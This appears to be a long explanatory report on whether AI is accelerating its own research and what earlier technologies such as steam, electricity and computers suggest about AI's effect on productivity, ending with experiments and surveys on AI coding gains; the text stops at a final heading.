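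### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strongly AI is now improving itself. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find still better algorithms. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep getting faster with no growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power. Their condition is

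return to research × research effort gained per point of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. From how scores rise with training compute, they infer that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the loop to sustain itself, a doubling of efficiency must therefore lead to a doubling of research effort, which produces the next doubling of efficiency. Since each doubling adds 4.5 points, each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

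The least certain part is how much effort each point adds in practice. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a survey this spring, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise in productivity over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research nearly 12 times as productive.

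Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power spent running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

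The "not yet" conclusion depends heavily on rough numbers. They cite, but do not use, an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. That rate would more than double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed. But they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If AI had only doubled productivity, each point would have added just over 4%. OpenAI's hundredfold increase also suggests that research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

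Even a loop that passed the test might pass it only briefly. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's maximum speed, AI research can at most double its speed on that chip. Once AI has made the easy parts of training efficient, the parts it can't improve will limit how much more efficient training can become.

### Capability and efficiency

Many models of research assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computing students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks this is implausible and divides AI's progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing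 power.

An explosion driven by software alone requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, as in the Baumol effect. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but a laboratory has to spread the same chips over more tasks and has no more automated researchers than before.

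Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each. AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year on his central estimate, while staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year. That gives an efficiency return of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1 for an explosion.

He measures capability with METR's time horizons. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people, and he attributes just under half of the growth in time horizons to better software. With σ at 0.61, the capability return is 3.45. This figure assumes that METR's software and research tasks are typical of all AI research, including work that is much harder to check.

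When Tadepalli varied his inputs 200,000 times across the range of published evidence, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. A firmer result is that the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of cases. It is also harder to estimate, because his sources' figures for efficiency growth range from 9% to 220% a year. Using only the lowest figure would give an efficiency return of 0.1, and using only the highest would give 1.4.

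He compares his efficiency return with earlier estimates of the return to software research.

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. A return just above 1 would also produce a very gradual explosion. At 1.07, each doubling of the total research ever done would eventually speed up progress in Tadepalli's model by only about 5%.

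The model could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which may be one of the main bottlenecks. It also assumes that AI research will always need people for something, so it doesn't cover the case where AI does all of the research.

### What the laboratories report

Nearly all the evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. It reported in September that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks and published only the totals. It also says its engineers added roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not necessarily mean more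 progress.

Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, reads the same companies' figures much more sceptically. Anthropic's chart shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks, but completing none of them on its own. At OpenAI, models succeeded without human help on only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas Mythos Preview reached that rate on three-hour tasks in METR's coding tests. Naam found no improvement by July. OpenAI's later figures weaken that point, because its agents' success rate on two- to four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. But that rate is still only 46%, far too low for an AI to work alone for weeks.

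Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. The gap is about as large as the uncertainty over how much AI helps researchers. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, Naam's range would mean that AI had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, rather than four times. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If they are a better guide than Anthropic's staff, Naam's estimate is close to correct.

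AI can also do a large share of the work without speeding up progress to the same degree. In September, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, and its later report on the model Haiku 5.5 put the figure at about 1.7. Neither estimate establishes a sustained doubling of pace. METR's November estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, without a lasting change in pace.

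METR's estimate is the best evidence against Naam's view that progress has not accelerated. METR does not accept payment for its work, and it criticised its host, Anthropic, saying that the public version of the company's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But METR relied on Anthropic's data and on the company's own version of the capabilities index, so its estimate is not fully independent.

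The most dramatic figure, which deserves the least weight, comes from informal polls in October. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, and the research equation suggests why. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Suppose that better methods produced half of Anthropic's earlier progress and all of the speed-up since. The methods must then be improving 2.8 times as fast as before, which with λ = 0.7 takes a little over four times as much research effort, a remarkable increase but well short of twelvefold.

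The speed-up also doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' definition requires progress to keep accelerating while computing power stays fixed. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but companies also use chips to run their AI researchers. If Anthropic's use of chips for this purpose has grown at a rate similar to OpenAI's, part of the speed-up came from computing power that cannot keep growing a hundredfold every six months. Infobae notes that METR also has little confidence in its conclusion that no major obstacle lies just ahead, and that its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study.

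METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. He adds that the company withheld the causes of the speed-up partly because disclosing them could help others go faster.

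The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of it takes more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to the Noahpinion blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in mathematics this year, and that the same persistence helps in AI research. His comparison fits the parts of AI research where a computer can check the answer quickly, but fits less well where researchers have to train a large model to test an idea.

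### From better AI to faster growth

AI research could accelerate explosively with little effect on most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI needs only the narrow capabilities to keep improving itself. It could therefore become extremely good at mathematics and programming while improving slowly at running a care home or settling a building dispute. Narrow progress might later lead to broad progress, for instance if AI discovered how to learn a new job from a few examples.

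Automated research could also speed up growth directly, by improving medicines, materials and machines. Ideas in these fields get harder to find much faster than they do in chips. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy imply a return to research of about a third. If AI permanently raised research effort tenfold, technology would eventually be about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been. That is a large gain, but the increase in growth would be temporary.

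Growth would stay fast only if research effort kept rising. If effort doubled every year, a return of a third would give technological progress of about 25% a year, close to explosive growth. That assumption is not absurd, since the world's AI computing capacity has recently been growing more than threefold a year. The increasing difficulty of finding new ideas therefore cannot rule out explosive growth on its own. The sceptics' argument also requires research to depend on something that AI cannot multiply. If experiments had half the weight in the equation for research effort and their number stayed fixed, progress would be about 12% a year. If experiments were a weak link, with σ below 1, progress would slow further as they became the limit on research.

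## History: what earlier technologies did to productivity

Sceptics can answer the models of explosive growth by pointing to the steady growth of income per person in the United States, which has averaged about 2% a year since 1870 and made Americans nearly 20 times as rich. In that time inventors developed practical electric light, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors and the internet, and many of their inventions automated part of the work of research. Yet none of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate, as Charles Jones points out in an article that Conversable Economist quotes.

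### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but for the next 60 years steam did almost nothing for British productivity. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), Crafts estimated how much steam added to labour productivity growth. He multiplied the growth in steam power per worker by steam engines' share of national income, then added what users saved as engines improved. Between 1850 and 1870, for example, steam power per worker grew by 5.2% a year, but steam engines' share of national income was only 1.2%, so the extra power added 0.06 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Savings from better engines added another 0.06. Crafts made a similar calculation for railways.

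| Period | Factory and mine engines | Railways | All steam (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam's contribution to productivity growth peaked 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. Early engines burned so much coal that water wheels remained cheaper for many jobs, and in 1830 Britain still got as much power from water as from steam. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £8 by 1870 because better boilers made high-pressure engines worth using.

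The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as factories gathering in cities where they could share suppliers and skilled workers. Crafts thinks these benefits were probably larger after 1850, so including them would increase steam's total effect but would not make it come any earlier.

The Industrial Revolution is the standard comparison for transformative AI, but its annual growth rates were modest. British output grew by 1.7% a year from 1780 to 1831 and by 2.4% from 1831 to 1873. AI could therefore be transformative without annual growth ever reaching double digits, if its effects lasted as long.

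### Electricity

The economist Paul David made electricity the standard example of a technology whose gains arrive slowly. His 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* compared the slow gains from computers with what followed the invention of the practical electric generator, or dynamo. Light bulbs and power stations were available by the early 1880s. But in 1900, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

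Factory buildings were a large part of the problem. According to History News Network, a single steam engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so owners built their factories on several floors around it. At first, many owners who bought electric motors used them only to turn sections of the old shafts. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then build light, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one department without stopping the rest.

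Few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked, and electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. Electric motors provided just over half of the power in American manufacturing by 1919 and nearly 80% by 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause rather than an invention in one or two industries.

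The rest of the economy gained much less. TFP rose by 22% over the decade in the whole private economy, or about 2% a year, and by only 14% in farming. David and Wright credit electricity with only part of the boom. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers for longer. These changes make it hard to say how much electricity would have achieved without them.

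Economists have disagreed about whether the same delay should recur with other technologies. In *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, Atkeson and Kehoe built a model in which manufacturers are slow to switch because they know their old plants so well. A new plant has better technology, but its staff need years to learn how to run it. Their 2007 paper, *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy*, concluded that other transitions will look like this one only if people have built up a lot of knowledge about the old technology. In an earlier version, they doubted that electricity was a useful parallel for computers, but David defended the parallel in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*.

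An insurance company with 40 years of procedures, forms and habits is in much the same position with AI as the owner of a steam-powered mill was with electricity. A new insurer has no old procedures to protect, and may grow quickly at the older company's expense. Productivity gains should also come sooner where AI can take over a job as it stands, for instance by answering the same emails in the same inbox as the clerk it replaces. In US Senate testimony titled *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart (2026) suggested asking whether firms can simply add AI to what they do now or must redesign their work, as they had to for electricity.

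A technology can also spread slowly because it isn't general enough yet. Rinehart cites research by Daniel Gross on tractors, which farmers in the American Wheat Belt adopted in the 1920s. Tractors took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt because early models suited only a narrow range of work. AI could spread just as unevenly.

### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." People now say much the same about AI, for example in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* (Bove, May 2026). Turner's explanation is that much of the new computing power went into competition in which gains cancel out.

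Crafts thinks the puzzle was smaller than Solow's remark implied. On the figures he uses, computers and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. That was half of all growth in that period and almost twice steam's peak contribution to British growth. He suggests the true paradox may be that people expected so much of computers.

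Labour productivity growth then rose from 1.54% a year in 1991–95 to 2.43% in 1996–2001. The contribution of computers and communications equipment to that growth rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, enough to account for the entire acceleration. However, this kind of accounting can't show what firms would have invested in if computers had not improved.

The boom lasted only about ten years. US labour productivity grew by roughly 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, compared with 1.5% in the two decades before and about 1.3% in the decade after. Ten years of growth at 2.8% instead of 1.5% makes an hour's work about 14% more productive than it would otherwise have been, so the surge looks much more like a one-time rise in the level of productivity than a lasting rise in its growth rate. Smartphones and cloud computing spread after 2004, but growth stayed slow. The slowdown extended beyond the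 United States, with productivity growth falling in 27 of 32 rich and middle-income countries, according to Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*.

### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics may misstate a new technology's effect on productivity. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that firms have to invest heavily in training, new procedures and new ways of organising work before they can use a technology such as AI well. Statisticians measure this investment poorly, so they underestimate productivity growth at first and overestimate it later. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a letter J.

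Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It buys an AI system, and for five years ten of the workers stop their usual work to redesign everybody's jobs around it. The firm now sells 90 units a year instead of 100. Statisticians still count all 100 workers as inputs but don't count the redesign as output, so measured productivity falls by 10%. If they valued the redesign at what the ten workers would otherwise have produced, measured productivity would not fall.

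In year six the ten workers go back to their usual work, and the better-organised firm sells 108 units.

| | Units sold | Redesign work | Measured productivity | TFP if the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Years 1 to 5 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Year 6 onwards | 108 | 0 | 108 | 100 |

Measured productivity jumps by a fifth in year six, but much of that jump only reverses the earlier fall. The other eight units are a return on five years of redesign, which cost 50 units. Statisticians who treated the redesign as an investment, like a new building, would count it among the firm's inputs. If such an investment has to earn eight units a year, TFP is no higher than it was at the start. It would rise only if the redesign earned more.

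Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software, American TFP was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures showed. This is a large correction to the level of productivity, but it would add less than 0.7 percentage points a year to growth even if the whole gap had opened up since 1995. The correction also couldn't easily explain the slowdown after 2004, unless firms' hidden investment grew even faster after the computer boom than during it.

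The J-curve also explains less of the delay in productivity gains from electrification than one might think. Factories used so few electric motors in 1900 that the cost of reorganising around them could hardly have held back American manufacturing as a whole. Much of the delay came from slow adoption, which is a real loss of output rather than an error in the statistics.

We would expect weak productivity growth whether AI is at the bottom of a J-curve or will never achieve much. People who believe a surge is coming therefore need separate evidence that firms are making the hidden investment and that it pays. The number of employees who spend their time redesigning work would be a better sign than the number who have a chatbot.

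### Gordon's great inventions

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, gives the best-known pessimistic account in his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. He argues that a remarkable group of inventions appeared in the late 19th century, including electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and sewers, and modern chemicals and medicines. Over the next hundred years, they changed how Americans ate, travelled and heated their homes, and helped more children survive.

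Many of these improvements could happen only once. When a city gets clean water, far fewer of its children die of typhoid, but it can't eliminate the same deaths again. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner by the late 1950s, but ordinary passengers today fly no faster. Gordon argues that computers have mainly changed communication, information and entertainment, which are a fairly small part of what people need.

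| Period | Growth in US output per hour | Growth in US output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.8% a year | 1.8% a year |
| 1920–1970 | 2.8% a year | 2.4% a year |
| 1970–2014 | 1.6% a year | 1.8% a year |

Gordon's figures show that the steady 2% growth in income per person is partly a coincidence. Productivity grew much faster in the middle period than before or after it, but people also worked fewer hours, so income per person rose less sharply. Gordon expected output per person to grow by only 0.8% a year over the following 25 years because of an ageing population, slower progress in education and weaker innovation. He has bet against Brynjolfsson on productivity in the 2020s.

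Gordon once asked people to choose between running water and everything invented since 2002. Most people would keep the water, which supports his view that recent inventions matter less. But the choice compares the total benefit of water with that of a single decade of electronics, and it is weak evidence about future inventions. Someone listing the great inventions in 1870 would have left out nearly all of Gordon's. His account is more useful as a standard for judging AI. Better software would not meet it, but robots that built cheap houses or drugs that prevented dementia would.

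Other writers see repeated waves of growth rather than a single great one. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, favours the theory that growth rises as firms put a major technology to full use and falls as they exhaust it. ITIF hopes that AI will bring the next rise, though not a revolution. Steam fits this theory badly. Its contribution to productivity growth fell by less than 0.2 percentage points after 1870, and Crafts finds it implausible that the end of the steam boom caused a general slowdown in late Victorian Britain.

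### Growth has accelerated before

The 2% record covers one country over 150 years. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated growth for the whole world over a much longer period.

| Period | World output | Output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.15% a year | 0.05% a year |
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% a year | 0.05% a year |
| 1820–1870 | 0.9% a year | 0.5% a year |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% a year | 1.3% a year |
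| 1913–1950 | 1.8% a year | 0.9% a year |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% a year | 2.9% a year |
| 1973–2001 | 3.1% a year | 1.4% a year |

The early figures rely heavily on guesswork, but growth clearly became much faster. It rose about tenfold, from 0.3% a year to 3%, which cut the time the world economy takes to double from more than 200 years to 23. Explosive growth would be another tenfold rise. An economist in 1750 who based a forecast on the previous few centuries would have greatly underestimated growth over the next two.

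This precedent is better evidence for large change than for fast change. The earlier acceleration took well over a century, and growth has slowed since 1973. Growth was also so high at its peak in large part because Japan and much of Europe were rebuilding after World War II and copying American methods.

In 1993, Michael Kremer, who also devised the O-ring theory, proposed a reason for the long acceleration. A larger population has more people who might think of something useful, such as a better plough. Better ploughs produce more food, which supports a larger population, which in turn produces more ideas. In his data, the world's population grew faster as it became larger for most of human history. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans reached the other regions, technology was most advanced in the region with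 the most people, Europe, Asia and Africa combined, followed by the Americas, Australia and then tiny Tasmania.

The feedback between population and output broke down when richer families began to have fewer children, and world population growth has been slowing since the 1960s. People who expect explosive growth think AI could restore the feedback, since extra output could pay for extra AI researchers much as extra food once supported extra people. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that in models of this kind, a tiny change in the returns to additional inputs determines whether growth settles down or explodes. That sensitivity is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but it doesn't settle which of the two outcomes AI will produce.

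Steady growth also needs explaining, because ideas have been getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, yet growth has not increased. Jones therefore suggests that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI might only let growth continue at 2% for a while longer. He calls this view pessimistic but possible.

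If he is right, AI could matter a great deal without visibly speeding up growth. Suppose that growth would fall to 1% a year without AI and stays at 2% with it. After 30 years people would be about a third richer than they would have been without AI, even though their incomes had grown no faster than in the past. A sceptic who predicted 2% growth would have been right about growth but could still have underestimated AI's effect on it.

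### Why three precedents prove little

Steam, electricity and computers are a very small sample. Suppose that every major technology had the same chance of permanently raising the growth rate, and that all three failed. By the usual 95% standard, we could rule out only a chance above 63%. Even with ten failures, we could rule out only a chance above 26%. The actual evidence is weaker because the technologies overlapped and depended on one another. Power stations ran on steam, and computers run on electricity.

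The answer also depends on which technologies we count. David and Wright complain that lists of major technologies have grown so long that they may include more revolutions than actually happened. Farming and industry each brought a lasting acceleration in growth, but electricity and the technologies that came after it did not do so in the United States. The sceptics' examples are more recent and better measured, but that doesn't make them more similar to AI.

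A better way to choose precedents is to ask what a technology replaces. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left many others to people. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900, compared with under 2% today, and most displaced farm workers found jobs in factories, offices and shops. Those remaining jobs limited how fast the economy could grow.

Growth can stay steady for a long time under these conditions. Jones and Tonetti build on a model by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu in which automation raises the share of income that goes to machines, while improvements in the machines lower it. The two effects can balance even when automation is far from complete. Past growth of 2% therefore doesn't rule out a later acceleration if machines eventually take over all human tasks.

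If AI replaces people only in some tasks, steam, electricity and computers are good guides. They suggest a delay of decades, followed by perhaps one extra percentage point of annual growth for about ten years. If AI can replace human labour in general, the supply of labour could grow as fast as factories can build the machines that provide it, which has never happened.

The closest historical case is probably the replacement of farm horses by tractors. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960, because tractors could do nearly everything the animals did. Growth did not explode, since every tractor still needed a driver, a mechanic and engineers to design the next model. A machine that could do those jobs too would remove the need for human workers, which has limited every technology in the historical record that sceptics cite.

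## Experiments, firm data and national statistics: what AI has added so far

AI already saves some workers a lot of time, but its effect on national productivity is so small that economists struggle to find it. Gains can shrink at every step from a single task to the whole economy. Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs to write code. If writing code takes up a third of her day, she saves a sixth of her time. If programmers' pay makes up a tenth of her employer's costs, the employer saves about 1.7%. If half of all firms save that much and the rest save nothing, costs across the economy fall by about 0.8%.

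Researchers have measured this shrinkage best in software, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record every change they make.

### Trials of single tasks

In a controlled trial, researchers decide at random who may use AI, or on which tasks, so AI is the likely cause of any clear difference in the results. Early trials found that AI saved a lot of time. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to build a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot took 56% less time, according to a review by Fruits and Stout (2026), *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*.

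Gains in ordinary work were smaller. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments in which companies gave a coding assistant to randomly selected developers. Those who used it completed 26% more tasks, but even with 4,867 developers in the sample, the true gain could have been between about 6% and 46%.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. In this trial, run by METR, 16 developers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. After a developer described a task, the researchers randomly allowed or barred the use of AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

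Because the developers defined the tasks in advance, they couldn't look more productive by splitting one job into several. But 16 people is a small sample, and they knew their projects so well that AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer. They also mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models. The 19% figure is therefore a poor guide to AI's effect today. The developers' misjudgment matters more, because much of the other evidence on AI consists of workers' and managers' own estimates.

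METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these results alongside those of the first trial:

| Developers | Change in time taken when AI was allowed | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
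| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the second trial probably underestimates the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for three of them and not affect the rest. AI would save her three hours out of 20, or 15%. If she withholds those three tasks, the trial will show no benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. METR now treats its figures as very weak evidence of how much AI helps.

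Trials in other professions have found larger gains, often for people with less experience. Fruits and Stout describe a 2025 trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues in which law students used AI on complex legal tasks. They worked 50 to 130% faster than students without it, cutting the time needed by between a third and just over half, and produced better documents. In the customer-service study that Acemoglu used, the least skilled fifth of workers gained 36%, more than twice the average. People who already know their jobs well do much of an economy's work, so averages from students and beginners probably overstate the gain.

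Workers don't necessarily use the time they save to produce more either. They might check their work more carefully or go home early. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish workers' answers about their use of ChatGPT to official records, and found essentially no effect on earnings or hours in 11 occupations exposed to AI up to 2024. Their study covers real jobs over a longer period than a trial can, but it does not measure output directly, and it ends before AI agents came into wide use.

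### From writing code to shipping software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents the clearest large gain inside a company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed changes to a program that a colleague usually checks before they take effect. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

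The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise had other causes, because everyone at the company was under pressure to produce more. Stricter comparisons therefore give smaller estimates of AI's effect.

| Comparison | Pull requests, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Average developer in April 2026 and in early 2025 | 2.09 |
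| The same developer before and after starting to use AI | 1.72 |
| The same, after removing changes that affected all developers in a given month | 1.46 |

He and colleagues prefer the last figure. Two stricter methods, which compare each user only with coworkers who had not yet started using AI, estimate average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither result is statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. Developers made only about 12% more pull requests when they first used AI, and took around nine months to double their output.

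Three checks make it less likely that developers simply gamed the target. The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, the number of pull requests that added new features doubled, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The checks can't show whether customers wanted the new features.

The company is also an unusually good place to use AI. It set no limit on AI spending, which reached $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request. He and his colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Most banks, hospitals and governments depend on old software, so they may benefit less.

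Checking the extra code became a bottleneck. The company made 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality did not collapse, although that measure misses flaws that nobody has found yet.

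*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched those who adopted AI with similar developers who had not. Tools that finish a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer raised the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own raised it to 180%. The gain was much smaller by the time the software reached users, according to MIT Sloan.

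| Stage | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Changes to code | Up to 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |
| App downloads and reviews | No corresponding rise |

A simple calculation shows how the gain could shrink this much. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed to release a program, and that programmers now write it 2.8 times as fast. If planning, testing and talking to customers take as long as before, the whole job takes 77% of the original time, which allows 30% more releases.

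Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This is good evidence that human tasks are weak links in software production, and the figure is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. But the estimate comes from one industry, and from a period when people still did most of the planning and testing. If AI took over those tasks too, releases could rise much faster.

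The lack of extra downloads is harder to interpret. People have limited time for apps, so a new one may mostly take users from an older one. Users may also need time to find the new apps. And app stores do not include the software that companies write for themselves, which could provide much of the benefit.

### What companies report

Outside software, the evidence comes mostly from surveys. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for their 2026 paper *Firm Data on AI*. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, it would save them less than 4% of a 40-hour week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next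 three years.

American executives in another survey were more positive. According to a summary in Patria.cz's *Víkendář*, economists at the US Federal Reserve found that firms already reported gains in labour productivity, exceeding 2% in finance and highly skilled services. The economists also described AI adoption as widespread but shallow. Firms that had not invested in AI cited outdated technology, a lack of skilled staff, worries about data and doubts about what AI could do.

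Executives mostly describe AI's benefits as still to come. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis examined about 490,000 earnings calls. By the end of 2025, about 15% of remarks on productivity concerned AI. Roughly 95% of those described gains that executives still expected, a share that had barely changed since 2023. Companies have a reason to sound hopeful about AI when talking to investors, but those that spoke well of it also invested more, so they probably meant it.

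Surveys cover many more industries than trials do, but an executive can only guess how productive her firm would have been without AI. The developers in METR's trial got the direction of the effect wrong even for tasks they had just finished.

The answers also depend heavily on the question. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans and 37% of workers used generative AI in August 2025. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026) gives a later figure of 41% for use at work. Such surveys count someone who asks a chatbot to reword one email as a user, just like a programmer who runs agents all day. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper from November, concludes that use is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

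### Growth from building AI

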